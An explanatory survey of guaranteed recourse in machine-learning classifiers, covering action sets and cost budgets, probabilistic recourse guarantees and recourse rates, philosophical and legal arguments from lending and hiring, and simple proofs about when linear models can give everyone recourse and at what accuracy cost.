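# Guaranteed recourse in machine-learning classifiers: the goal, the training methods and the trade-offs

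## What it means for a classifier to guarantee recourse

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes. Lenders, employers and public agencies use classifiers built from past records to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Some of the people these models turn down can change the result, for example by paying off a credit card and applying for the loan again. Others can't, because the decision depends on something like their age or because the change needed is more than they could manage. A person has *recourse* if at least one action open to them would make the same model approve them. Guaranteed recourse requires whoever builds the model to make sure that everyone it turns down, or nearly everyone, has such an action.

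### Scores, thresholds and errors

A binary classifier gives one of two answers, usually in two steps. It first computes a score $g(x)$ from a person's *features*, a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ such as income, number of credit cards and years of credit history. It then compares the score with a threshold $\theta$. If $g(x) \ge \theta$, the output is $f(x) = 1$, an approval; otherwise $f(x) = 0$, a denial.

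The past records also carry a *label* $y$ for each person, which is 1 if they actually repaid and 0 if they didn't. Training adjusts the numbers inside $g$ to make a *training loss* small. This loss measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one. It changes in jumps, which makes it awkward to minimise, so practitioners often use a substitute. The hinge loss, listed in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, is $\max(0, 1 - y s)$, where $s$ is the raw score and the labels are written as $-1$ and $+1$. This loss is also above zero for right answers that fall too close to the boundary.

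Four measures of quality are common. *Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that agree with the labels. *Precision* is the share of approved people who repay. *Recall* is the share of would-be repayers whom the model approves. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, and is low if either is low. All four depend on the threshold. Google's machine-learning course explains that raising it tends to reduce wrongful approvals and increase wrongful denials. The course also warns about using accuracy on imbalanced data. If only 1% of cases are positive, a model that denies everyone is 99% accurate, even though it gives nobody recourse.

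### Actions, action sets and budgets

The formal definition goes back to Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, who had presented an early version at a workshop in 2018. An *action* is a vector $a$ that shifts a person's features from $x$ to $x + a$. The *action set* $A(x)$ holds all the actions open to a person with features $x$. That person has recourse under the model $f$ if

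$$\text{there is some } a \in A(x) \text{ with } f(x + a) = 1.$$

In practice, the action set is a collection of constraints. A feature is *immutable* if no change to it is permitted, and *actionable* if the person can change it. Some actionable features can change in only one direction, such as education level, which can rise but not fall. Some take only whole numbers. Other constraints link features. Examples in *Prediction Without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) include marital status, where switching "married" on must switch "single" off. Another is account history, where adding two years must also add two years to the person's age.

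Ustun and colleagues point out that a model could technically give everyone recourse while requiring somebody to raise their income from $50,000 to $1 million. A *cost budget* $\varepsilon$ excludes such unreasonable actions. A cost function $c(a \mid x)$ measures the effort an action takes. It is zero for doing nothing and never decreases as the change gets bigger. Only actions with $c(a \mid x) \le \varepsilon$ count.

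Whether a person has recourse also depends on how the cost function is defined. A common unit is the percentile shift, which measures how far an action moves a person up or down the population's ranking on a feature. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2024) counts only the largest single shift. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) adds the shifts together in its main experiments, on the grounds that raising income and cutting debt is harder than doing either alone. Suppose an action moves someone ten percentile points on income and ten on debt. Its cost is 10 under the first rule and 20 under the second, so with a budget of 15, the action is available only under the first rule, even though the person and the model are the same.

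A person's *reachable set* is every combination of feature values they can attain, $\{x + a : a \in A(x)\}$. If the model denies every point in this set, the person has a *fixed prediction*, which no action in $A(x)$ can change.

### A small example

A hypothetical lender's model adds a person's savings, in thousands, to twice their years of credit history, and approves them if the total is at least 12. An applicant with savings of 4,000 and 3 years of credit history scores $4 + 2 \times 3 = 10$, so the model denies her.

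She needs two more points to reach 12, so she has recourse if she can save another 2,000. If her credit history is treated as fixed and her savings can rise by at most 1,000, the best score she can reach is 11, and she has a fixed prediction. If her credit history can grow, she has recourse again, because waiting one year adds the two points she needs.

The model was the same throughout. Whether she has recourse depends on the action set as much as on the classifier, and somebody has to write that action set down. (Changing the model works as well, of course: with a threshold of 11 she has recourse even under the tightest constraints.)

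The share of people who appear to have recourse can depend heavily on which constraints are enforced. Kothari and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a standard model that scores people by a weighted sum of their features, on credit records of people with home-equity loans. Under a full list of constraints, including those that tie features together, 22.2% of the people the model denied had no recourse. When the researchers enforced only the simple rules about direction and whole numbers on the same model, about 99% appeared to have recourse. The simple rules therefore missed most of the people who had none.

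Removing actions from the action set can only take recourse away, so a person who has no recourse under constraints that apply to everyone also has none under their own tighter constraints. But a person who has recourse under the universal constraints may still lack it in practice, because they may face limits that no data dictionary records. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend using audits with universal constraints to flag harmful models, not to certify safe ones.

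### Explaining a denial is a different thing

Much of this research grew out of work on explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people how the facts would have had to differ for the decision to be different. In the paper's example, a lender denies a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them that they would have got it with an income of £45,000. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require explaining how the model works internally.

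A counterfactual explanation can be true but useless to the person who receives it. "With savings of 6,000 you would have been approved" is correct for the invented applicant even if her savings can't rise past 5,000. Wachter and colleagues conceded that a single counterfactual may rest on accurate data that the person cannot change, and suggested offering several different ones. That helps if the person can act on one of them, but it doesn't help someone whose prediction is fixed.

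Ustun and colleagues treat recourse as a property of a finished model and the people it judges, so it can be tested whether or not anybody receives an explanation. They object to the earlier method for two reasons. It places no limits on which features may change, so it can suggest impossible changes. It also considers only changes that would give the person the same features as somebody in the training data, so recourse may exist even when the method finds none.

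The term "recourse" is used in more than one sense. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) defines "a recourse" as a recommended change, meaning a feasible counterfactual that is close to the person's present features and alters few of them. A guarantee concerns the older sense, the ability to change the decision, which a person must have before any such change can be recommended.

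### Finding, checking and training

Three different jobs go under the name of algorithmic recourse. One is to *find* an action for a particular person under a finished model, usually the cheapest:

$$\min_{a \in A(x)} c(a \mid x) \quad \text{subject to } f(x + a) = 1.$$

Another task is to *check* whether any action exists at all. One workable action is enough for a "yes", but a "no" requires proof that every action fails. Kothari and colleagues therefore allow a checking method to answer yes with an action, answer no with a proof, or abstain. Many tools for finding actions can't support a "no". Some don't search exhaustively and miss actions that exist. Others can't enforce all the constraints and return actions that nobody could take.

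Guaranteeing recourse means *training* the model so that people it denies have a practical action that would change the decision. Kanamori and colleagues illustrate this with two small decision trees, models made of if-then questions, which both deny the same loan applicant. Under the first tree, the applicant can get the loan by reducing the number of loans they already have. Under the second, they would have to change their education or the purpose of the loan, which the paper treats as impractical. Even a perfect search tool could not find a practical action under the second tree, so the lender has to deploy the first to give this applicant recourse.

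Training classifiers to provide recourse was neglected for years. Ustun and colleagues designed their tools to leave model development unchanged, and Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) knew of no earlier attempt when they trained neural networks for recourse in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*. Such training is useful because reasonable actions do not always exist under a model optimised for accuracy alone, as Kanamori, Kobayashi and Takagi (2025) note in *Learning Gradient Boosted Decision Trees with Algorithmic Recourse*. Finding actions and checking for recourse still matter, because a training method needs a way to search for actions while it runs, and somebody should verify the result afterwards.

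### How strong a guarantee

"Everyone has recourse" can mean several things. The strongest meaning is the *universal recourse guarantee* of Ustun and colleagues, which requires that every person the model could be applied to has recourse, regardless of the population. Only some models can provide this guarantee.

A weaker guarantee covers only the people in a sample, such as the lender's file of past applicants. In the invented example, if credit history is fixed and savings can rise by at most 1, a denied person has recourse only if they already score 11 or more. If every denied applicant in the file scores at least 11, the classifier passes the check, but a new applicant who scores 10 would still have a fixed prediction.

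In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) check recourse for a whole region of possible people at once, such as all plausible job applicants. They define the region by bounds on each feature and other constraints. They call it *responsive* if everyone in it has recourse and *confined* if nobody does. A region can also be neither. The check needs no data about actual people, but it is only as good as the description of who might be classified.

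Then there is the *probabilistic recourse guarantee*, which accepts some exceptions and puts a number on them. Ross and colleagues require that

$$\Pr[x \text{ has recourse}] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

for a person drawn at random from the population (this $\epsilon$ is a share of people, not a cost budget). They estimate that share from a limited calibration sample, which may be unrepresentative by bad luck, so they add a second number $\alpha$ for the chance that the whole procedure fails. With both set at 0.05, as in their experiments, the promise reads: with 95% confidence, at least 95% of people are approved or have recourse. It holds only while new applicants come from the same population as the sample.

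Ross and colleagues count doing nothing as an action, so anyone the model approves automatically has recourse.

### Two recourse rates

This leads to two different measures. The *recourse rate among the denied* is the share of denied people who have recourse. The *recourse rate among all* is the share of everybody who is either approved at once or has recourse. If the model approves a share $p$ of people, then

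$$\text{rate among all} = p + (1 - p) \times \text{rate among the denied}.$$

Suppose a model approves 90 of 100 people, and 5 of the 10 it denies have recourse. The recourse rate is 50% among the denied but 95% among all 100 people, if the approved are counted as having recourse.

In practice, too, the recourse rate among all people can be far higher than the rate among those denied. Ross and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network, with no recourse objective, on bail records, and it gave about 95% of people the favourable prediction. Their more thorough search found recourse for 31.7% of the rest, which made the rate among all people 97.0%. A faster, cruder search found recourse for none of them, yet the rate among all people was still 95.2%. This model could therefore meet a target of 95% of all people without offering recourse to anyone it denied.

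Ross and colleagues report the rate among everyone because it measures how many people can end up with a good outcome, including those approved immediately. But a denied applicant cares about the rate among the denied. Hossain and colleagues report both, calling the rate among the denied "validity" and the rate among everyone the "recourse ratio", and attach their guarantee to validity. A lender using their method can ask for a model under which, with stated confidence, at least 70% of rejected applicants have recourse. This guarantee applies to rejected applicants as a population, so up to 30% of them could still have no recourse. Hossain and colleagues note that it also doesn't guarantee equal rates across groups.

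### Why accuracy has to be part of the problem

A classifier can meet any target for the rate among all if its threshold is set to zero, so that it approves everyone. Ross and colleagues mention this trivial solution. Nobody is left without recourse because nobody is denied, but the classifier no longer distinguishes between people, and the rate among the denied is undefined. Milder versions are harder to spot. Lowering the threshold a little raises the rate among all by approving more people, so that rate means little without the approval rate.

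For this reason the training problem has accuracy as its objective and recourse as its constraint. Kanamori and colleagues write it as

$$\min_{f} \; \text{error rate}(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{share of people without recourse} \le \delta,$$

where recourse has to fit within the cost budget and approved people again count as having it. With $\delta = 0$ this demands recourse for the entire sample, which they regard as too strict to be compatible with good accuracy in many cases, and raising $\delta$ buys accuracy back.

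Including accuracy in the training objective doesn't always rule out the trivial solution of approving everyone. Kothari and colleagues give a made-up dataset of 150 borrowers with two yes-or-no features, whether the person has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Both can only change from no to yes. In three of the four combinations, most people repay. Among the 42 borrowers with two yeses, 15 repay and 27 don't. The most accurate classifier denies those 42 and approves the rest, with 68% accuracy. But the 42 can never move to another combination, so the only way to give them recourse is to approve them. Since most people in the other three groups repay, the most accurate model with recourse for everyone approves all 150 people, and its accuracy is 60%.

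## The moral and legal arguments for guaranteeing recourse

In the example of the 150 borrowers, giving everyone recourse reduced accuracy, and a lender needs a reason to accept that. Philosophers and computer scientists have offered several since 2019. Some are reasons to give everyone recourse, but others justify only giving it to most people, or only telling people what their situation is.

### Agency over decisions that affect a livelihood

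Ustun and colleagues argue from agency. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. People should have some agency over decisions that affect their livelihood.
2. When a model makes the decision, agency means being able to change its output through one's own actions.
3. A person with a fixed prediction can't do that for as long as the model is in use.
4. So models that make such decisions should provide recourse.

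They apply this to areas covered by equal opportunity laws, such as lending and hiring, and to others where people should have agency, such as the allocation of social services. They also want recourse to be a policy goal separate from transparency and explanation, because neither gives anyone a way to change a decision. A linear classifier simple enough to print on a page can still deny someone because of their age. A regulator could instead require a recourse audit of every model, or require lenders to send rejected applicants a list of actions that would get them approved. If no action could change the prediction, the list would be empty, so the problem would be visible the first time it occurred.

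The second premise is the easiest to dispute. A rejected loan applicant can still exercise agency by applying to another lender, persuading a loan officer or showing that their file contains a mistake. The argument is therefore strongest where a single model controls access, as with a public benefit, and weaker where applicants can choose among many lenders with different models.

If the argument works, it applies to each person separately, so an applicant left out of a 95% guarantee has the same complaint as they would have had with no guarantee. But Ustun and colleagues don't treat recourse as absolute, because they accept that immutable features may be worth including to improve predictions or make a model harder to manipulate. The argument therefore supports a presumption that everyone should have recourse, which a lender needs a good reason to override.

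They make a narrower claim about predictions of reoffending, where nobody has a general right to recourse. They argue that a model that uses age and criminal history should let defendants change a prediction that they will reoffend by clearing their criminal history, since otherwise it would class some people as likely reoffenders solely because of their age.

### Planning and trust

*The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) gives a fuller philosophical defence. It starts from the fact that people make long plans in which each step depends on the one before. Someone may want a loan to buy a car, so that they can drive to a better job and support a family. If they don't get the loan, the rest of the plan fails too. People can only plan this way if they can trust that they will usually be able to recover from a setback. Algorithms and bureaucracies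 now cause many of these setbacks, so people need a dependable way to reverse those decisions.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe recourse as "dependable" because they treat it as a *robust good*, the philosopher Philip Pettit's term for something that delivers a benefit across many possible situations and not only in the actual one. A friend, for example, would still favour you if circumstances changed. A person has recourse in this sense if they could get unfavourable decisions reversed in a range of situations and know that they could, so getting one denial reversed by luck isn't enough.

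They also offer a Kantian version of the argument, as an alternative to the one based on Pettit. On this view, human dignity rests on the capacity to choose one's own goals and direct one's own life. Both depend on long-term planning, so respect for dignity is also a reason to secure recourse.

They cite a New Jersey study of people whose driving licences the state had suspended to show how far the effects of one official decision can spread. Of these people, 42% said they had lost their jobs, and 45% of those said they couldn't find another. This is decent evidence that such decisions can wreck people's plans, though the study didn't measure how much recourse would have helped.

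Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) reply in *Explanation Hacking* that people can also plan better when they know which options are closed. They imagine a bank that rejects a 65-year-old mainly for being too close to retirement. If the bank tells him so, he can stop applying and make other arrangements. On this view, the planning argument supports telling people honestly where they stand but doesn't require guaranteeing them recourse.

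That reply seems right about planning but less convincing about trust. Accurate bad news helps the applicant plan without the loan, but it doesn't give him a way to recover if nothing can replace it. When a path to approval does exist, applicants can't plan on it unless they know about it. So a model trained to provide recourse delivers only part of what Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want. The lender also has to tell people about the path and keep it open long enough for them to use it.

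A robust good is one that a person has across many situations. A probabilistic guarantee ensures only that most people have recourse under one model, so it doesn't by itself make recourse robust. Suppose that three lenders each leave 5% of people without recourse. If the exclusions are independent, about one person in 8,000 has no recourse with any of them. If all three models penalise the same immutable feature, it could be one in 20. A guarantee for most people therefore serves the planning argument well only if the same people aren't repeatedly excluded.

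### Real freedom, equal opportunity and universal access

In *From Explanation to Recommendation*, Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) use the capability approach, first developed by the economist Amartya Sen. It judges how well off people are by their *capabilities*, the things they are really free to do or be. Two people with the same income and savings can have different capabilities, for example because one has a disability or faces discrimination. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien treat recourse as a capability, so someone who isn't really free to carry out a recommendation doesn't have recourse, even if the change is physically possible.

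The capability standard is a way to judge recourse more than an argument for guaranteeing it, and it rests on an explicit assumption that recourse is desirable. It makes a guarantee harder to meet because it accounts for each person's own limits. It also gives a reason to extend recourse to each additional person, because recourse makes that person freer. But it doesn't establish when that reason becomes a duty, and a lender would have to weigh the reason against other effects on people's lives. On its own, the capability argument supports giving recourse to as many people as is reasonable.

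Kothari and colleagues argue that a model violates rights such as equal opportunity and universal access when it gives fixed denials for loans or interviews, because those denials shut people out of credit or employment. They make this argument briefly, and the two rights support different conclusions.

Equal opportunity concerns how people's opportunities compare, so a lender could make opportunities equal by giving recourse to nobody. An argument for guaranteeing recourse therefore needs a further premise, such as that people shouldn't lose opportunities because of traits they can't change. That premise would count against a permanent denial based on age. It is a much weaker objection to a denial based on a past default, which can be just as permanent if the model uses whether someone has *ever* defaulted.

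Universal access does support recourse for everyone, but it is a demanding premise. It is plausible for a public benefit and less so for a large unsecured loan. Of the 42 borrowers in the earlier example, 15 would have repaid. They have the strongest complaint, because the model wrongly rejects them and they can do nothing to change its decision. It is less clear that the other 27, who would default, are entitled to a way to get the loan.

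### Who decides what people can do

The best-known criticism of telling people what to change comes from Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. They identify four assumptions behind such advice:

- *A change in a feature corresponds to an action.* A person told to raise their income might change jobs, which resets their length of employment and may leave them still below the threshold.
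- *The data show how changes compare in difficulty.* One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income, and a competitor's with $10,000. Neither figure measures what the change would cost a particular applicant.
- *The decision can be separated from the rest of life.* Staying in a job to qualify for credit may mean giving up a new one with better health insurance.
- *The model is stable, consistent in direction and limited to yes or no.* In practice, lenders retrain models, more of a good thing may stop helping, and loans come at different interest rates.

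A guarantee avoids part of this criticism, because the lender only has to ensure that each applicant has at least one workable change, not pick the best one. But whoever checks the guarantee must still define the action set, the changes people can make, and can make the same mistakes there. If the action set treats income and length of employment as independent, the check may count the job-changer as having recourse when he has none. And if any approval counts, the check will also credit recourse to a borrower who could only get a loan at a ruinous interest rate.

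Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give similar examples. Ustun and colleagues treated current debt as something a person can reduce, but an American with a huge student loan at a high interest rate may never pay it down, and US law rarely allows bankruptcy to cancel it. An undocumented immigrant may be unable to open a savings account. Even paths that work separately can conflict. Research universities may tell a rejected academic to publish more, while liberal arts colleges tell her to publish no more and teach. Each employer could truthfully say she has recourse, but she can't follow both paths.

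Collecting more information about applicants would help, but Barocas and colleagues point out that it would also undermine the autonomy it is meant to respect. The lender would need to know about an applicant's health, family and future plans, and privacy is part of autonomy. The lender also gains power, because it can resolve every uncertainty in its own favour. Barocas and colleagues propose that decision-makers should at least disclose how they generate explanations, and that lawmakers should consider a legal duty to act in the applicant's best interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want panels of affected people and outside experts to decide which actions count.

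None of this defeats the case for guaranteeing recourse, but it shows that a guarantee means little if the lender alone decides the action set and keeps it private.

### Who carries the burden

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object that recourse makes the applicant responsible for a problem that may lie with the bank. They compare recourse to a landlord's advice after a fire. The fire spread through a block of flats because the developer had used flammable materials, in breach of safety regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that it wouldn't have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along the walls and had installed several fountain walls. The tenants could act on this advice in their next flat, but the advice would be absurd and would hide the developer's use of flammable materials.

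Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think the bank could do the same to its 65-year-old applicant. It could tell him that he would have got the loan with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year. That might be true and feasible, but it would conceal that his age counted most against him, which he would need to know to challenge the decision. A complex model can have thousands of such explanations for one denial, so a company can search for one that suits it, a practice they call *explanation hacking*.

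Venkatasubramanian and Alfano anticipate a form of the objection and accept that disadvantaged people may need recourse most often while having the least time, money and energy to use it. They reply that society can work on the underlying insecurity and improve recourse at the same time. They also point out that recourse already exists and that the well-off have more of it. A wealthy person can pay a lawyer to get a parking ticket cancelled, and a well-connected one can call in a favour to get a job.

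This is a good answer to the charge that recourse distracts from larger reforms, but it doesn't answer the charge of concealment. Building recourse into the model helps a little, because the lender then has to change its own system before anyone applies instead of leaving the whole problem to the applicant. Yet a model can provide recourse to everyone and still treat people unfairly. If it requires the 65-year-old to clear $50,000 of debt and approves an otherwise identical 45-year-old outright, both count as successes in the recourse rate among all. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would require the bank to give the main reasons for every decision and to present any advice separately as a recommendation, both of which a lender could do under a recourse guarantee.

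### Paths that are open but unreasonable

For some people, even the easiest path is too demanding. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a would-be pilot with poor eyesight whose only options are somewhat risky laser surgery or an eye transplant. Presenting these as his way forward implies that he alone is to blame if he takes neither. They propose an upper limit on the burden a person can be expected to bear. If the easiest path exceeded that limit, the notice would still describe it but add that it is probably too onerous to pursue. Officials could also count how often this happens, and a high count would suggest that wider reform is needed.

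Sullivan and Verreault-Julien are wary of this because the system usually doesn't know enough about a person to judge what is too hard for them, and saying so may discourage someone who could have managed it. The proposed notice still describes the path, which narrows the disagreement. The disagreement mostly disappears if the limit is used for measurement and not for advice. An auditor can apply a cost budget and count the would-be pilot as having no recourse, so that an unreasonable path doesn't count in the lender's favor. The applicant can still see the path and decide whether to try it.

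### When a fixed decision is the right one

Kothari and colleagues think some models should not provide recourse. In content moderation they want fixed predictions, because a model that responds to superficial changes lets malicious users get forbidden posts through by disguising them. They would run the same check for both purposes, but a proof that no action can change the prediction reveals a problem in lending and is the desired result in moderation.

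Ideally, a model would respond to real improvement and ignore changes that only improve appearances, whether it is used for lending, content moderation or anything else. Like a moderator, a lender has reason to resist such changes, which can make an applicant look more creditworthy without making them more likely to repay. People who act on recourse in this way can raise a model's error rate. But a moderator should approve a post once its author has removed the forbidden material.

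Disguise isn't always wrong, though. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano mention a real hiring tool that favoured applicants named Jared, and consider a Black applicant who changes the name on a CV so that employers take it seriously. A name has nothing to do with the job, so the change is manipulation in a technical sense, but they think the unfairness of the screening may justify it. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien go further and argue that gaming isn't a problem from the user's point of view, because it makes people freer if it gets them something they value. On their view, any reason to prevent gaming has to come from the interests of others, so an argument based only on the applicant's freedom can't settle which actions a lender should have to accept.

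### Contesting a decision instead of adapting to it

In ordinary speech, seeking recourse often means disputing a decision. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call this *appeal* and separate it from recourse in the narrow sense of changing one's features. If a credit file wrongly lists a default on a loan that the applicant repaid in full, a recourse tool might tell her to spend two years rebuilding her credit, when she needs someone to correct the file. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest that every notice should offer both routes by telling people what would have led to approval and whom to contact if they think they already meet those conditions.

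They would also let other people act for someone who can't. Their example is a hospital patient on morphine whose insurer refuses to pay because it has labelled the treatment "non-routine". Relatives should be able to challenge that label, and formal representatives could do the same for children or people with disabilities.

Even when an applicant's file is correct, the decision may be worth contesting because the rule itself may be unjust. Recourse methods often leave out the facts that would most help her contest it. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations designed to show the easiest change may hide that a decision depended largely on an immutable characteristic such as race, leading the applicant to believe that the result had been under her control. Ustun and colleagues suggest that recourse could help a challenge in one way. If a person could change a prediction in 16 ways and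 15 of them were legally contestable, the full list would be evidence against the model.

However, a right to contest decisions can't replace recourse. Someone with an accurate file, judged by a lawful rule, has nothing to correct and little to appeal. If the model's decision is also fixed, contesting it would get them a hearing but probably the same decision, while recourse would give them a way to change it.

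### What the law requires

US credit law and the EU's data protection law give people rights to reasons for a decision, to see and correct their data, and sometimes to human review. Neither requires that a rejected applicant have a way to gain approval.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to a statement of specific reasons, and its implementing rule, Regulation B, requires these to be the principal reasons for the decision. Barocas and colleagues show from the legislative history that Congress wanted these notices to educate people about how their credit was deficient. But under the official interpretation of Regulation B, a creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that it was too short. The interpretation also lets a creditor pick reasons by comparing the applicant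 with the average applicant, which does not show what would be enough for approval.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a 2022 circular that creditors owe specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. It added in a 2023 circular that they can't tick a reason on the sample form if it isn't the real one. Both circulars concern the accuracy of the reasons. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, people can also dispute errors in their credit files.

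Regulation B allows credit-scoring systems to use age, as long as they don't count it against applicants aged 62 or over. A system that marked down a 65-year-old for his age would break the rule, but he could only find out if the lender gave him the true reason. A 22-year-old could lawfully lose points for her age, and she could not regain them until she got older.

The leading EU judgment is *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled her to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different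 data would have changed the result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, though such an explanation could concern something she had no power to change. Other articles of the GDPR let people correct inaccurate data and, for certain fully automated decisions, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

Colorado passed a broader law on AI in consequential decisions in 2024, and an amended version is due to take effect in January 2027. The 2024 text required companies to give consumers the principal reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct errors in their personal data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. A company could have met all three duties by accurately telling someone that they were denied because of a feature they couldn't change, checking their data, and confirming the denial on appeal.

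## What can be proved: when recourse for everyone is possible and what it costs

A regulator would need to know whether a useful model can provide recourse for everyone before requiring it. For simple models, the answer can be proved, usually in a few lines. Whether everyone can have recourse depends mainly on how freely people can change the features the model uses. How much accuracy is lost depends on how often people repay when they have feature values that others can reach.

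### When people can change every feature

The first proofs concern linear classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of the features, $g(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$. The invented lender's model is linear, with weights of 1 on savings and 2 on years of credit history, and a threshold of 12.

Ustun and colleagues prove that a linear classifier gives everyone recourse if it uses only actionable features and doesn't give everybody the same answer. The proof has four steps:

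1. Take any denied person, with features $x$.
2. The classifier doesn't deny everyone, so it approves some combination of features $x'$.
3. Every feature is actionable, so the person can take the action $a = x' - x$.
4. Their new features are $x + a = x'$, which the classifier approves.

The proof doesn't use the weights, so it works for any classifier, linear or not. But step 3 requires "actionable" to mean that people can change every feature to any value, whatever its current value. Suppose an employer's model rejects applicants with a PhD as overqualified. People can gain a PhD but can't give one up, so a rejected applicant with a PhD has no recourse. Ustun and colleagues call such a feature conditionally immutable. They suggest that an impact assessment should check whether people can alter all of a model's features regardless of their current values.

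The proof also sets no cost budget, so even a drastic change counts as recourse.

### When one changeable feature is enough

If features have no upper or lower limits, a linear classifier needs only one actionable feature to give everyone recourse, as long as its weight isn't zero. A denied person falls short of the threshold by $\theta - g(x)$. Raising feature $j$ by $a_j$ adds $w_j a_j$ to the score, so with a positive weight they can close the gap with

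$$a_j = \frac{\theta - g(x)}{w_j}.$$

If the weight is negative, they lower the feature instead. Under the invented lender's model, someone with no savings and no credit history could qualify by saving 12,000. If the weight on savings were 0.01, they would need 1.2 million but would still have recourse by the proof's definition.

This argument requires a linear model, in which each extra unit of savings adds the same amount to the score. It fails if savings beyond the first 10,000 add nothing to the score.

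### Limits and immutable features

When features have limits, as most real ones do, a single immutable feature can leave people without recourse. Suppose a lender requires three points. It gives one point each for a savings account, a steady job and a year without missed payments, and subtracts two if the applicant has ever defaulted. Applicants who have never defaulted can reach three points, but those who have can reach at most one. Ustun and colleagues prove the general result with an example of this form.

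A calculation in their appendix gives an exact test for a linear classifier when people can change each feature independently within a range. The test is to leave the immutable features unchanged, set every actionable feature to whichever end of its range gives the higher score, and compute the total score. The person has recourse if and only if that score reaches the threshold. If everyone can move the actionable features across the same range, a lender can check whether recourse is guaranteed for everyone by testing only the worst combination of immutable features. Here that gives $3 - 2 = 1$, so the guarantee fails unless the lender reduces the penalty or lowers the threshold.

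The sum is no longer enough when features depend on each other, as account history and age do. Lawless and colleagues handle many such cases with a method that searches for confined regions, which are groups of possible people in which nobody has recourse. To prove that a region is confined, the method derives a contradiction by combining the limits on actions with the requirement for approval. Whole-number features would normally make this slow, but Lawless and colleagues prove that the method can treat them as continuous without changing the answer, provided the links between features are simple and not circular.

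Testing known applicants is a poor substitute for such a proof. Lawless and colleagues used records of people with home-equity loans and divided the possible applicants into 155 groups by their immutable features. In 37.4% of the groups, every member in the training data had recourse but some other possible member didn't.

### The most accurate classifier can leave people stuck

Ustun and colleagues also give an example in which accuracy and recourse conflict. Each of $d$ features is 0 or 1, and a person's chance of repaying is

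$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\alpha - \sum_j x_j\right)}.$$

The most accurate classifier approves people whose chance is at least 50%, which means those with $\sum_j x_j \ge \alpha$. If $\alpha$ is between $d-1$ and $d$, it approves only people with a 1 on every feature, so anyone with a 0 on an immutable feature has a fixed prediction.

With three features and $\alpha = 2.5$, people with three 1s repay 62% of the time and people with two repay 38%. The classifier is the most accurate one available, but 38% of the people it approves default, so Ustun and colleagues go too far in describing this kind of classifier as perfectly accurate. Their point still holds, because if everyone with three 1s repaid and nobody else did, the same classifier would make no mistakes and would still leave people without recourse.

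Guaranteeing recourse need not reduce accuracy much here. Suppose one of the three features is immutable, people can freely change the other two, and each of the eight combinations is equally common. The most accurate classifier is right 73.3% of the time. If the lender ignores the immutable feature and approves everyone with a 1 on the other two, everyone has recourse and accuracy falls to 70.3%. The loss is small because the lender approves only one extra combination.

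### Stricter thresholds

Raising the threshold can remove recourse even if the rest of the model stays the same. Ustun and colleagues mention a model that might provide recourse at a 50% cutoff but not at an 80% cutoff. (They call the percentage a risk of default, but the example only makes sense if it is the chance of repaying.) A logistic regression turns a score $s$ into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so a 50% cutoff requires a score of 0 and an 80% cutoff requires about 1.39. An applicant whose best attainable score is 1 can reach 73%, which meets the 50% cutoff but not the 80% one.

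A stricter threshold never adds combinations of features to the approved set, so it can't raise the recourse rate among all people, but it can raise the rate among the denied. Suppose a model denies 10 of 100 people, none of whom has recourse. If a stricter threshold denies 20 more, all of whom have recourse, the rate among the denied rises from 0% to 67%, although nobody is better off.

### How much effort recourse takes

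Ustun and colleagues give an upper bound on the average cost of recourse, for costs proportional to the straight-line length of an action. The bound as printed is wrong. It relies on a formula for the cost of the cheapest action,

$$\frac{|w_A \cdot x_A|}{\lVert w_A \rVert^2},$$

where $x_A$ and $w_A$ are the actionable features and their weights, and $\lVert w_A \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The formula omits the threshold and the immutable features, which both affect how far someone is from approval. It also squares a length that it shouldn't. Take a classifier with one feature, a weight of 2 and a threshold of 0. A person at $-3$ has to move 3 units to be approved, but the formula gives $6/4 = 1.5$. If they are the only person denied, the bound on the average is also 1.5, half the true cost.

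The correct formula follows from a theorem by Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*:

$$\text{least cost} = \frac{\theta - g(x)}{\lVert w_A \rVert}.$$

The action must add $\theta - g(x)$ to the score. An action of a given length adds the most when it changes the features in proportion to their weights, adding $\lVert w_A \rVert$ per unit of length. The full theorem also covers cases where some features are harder to change than others.

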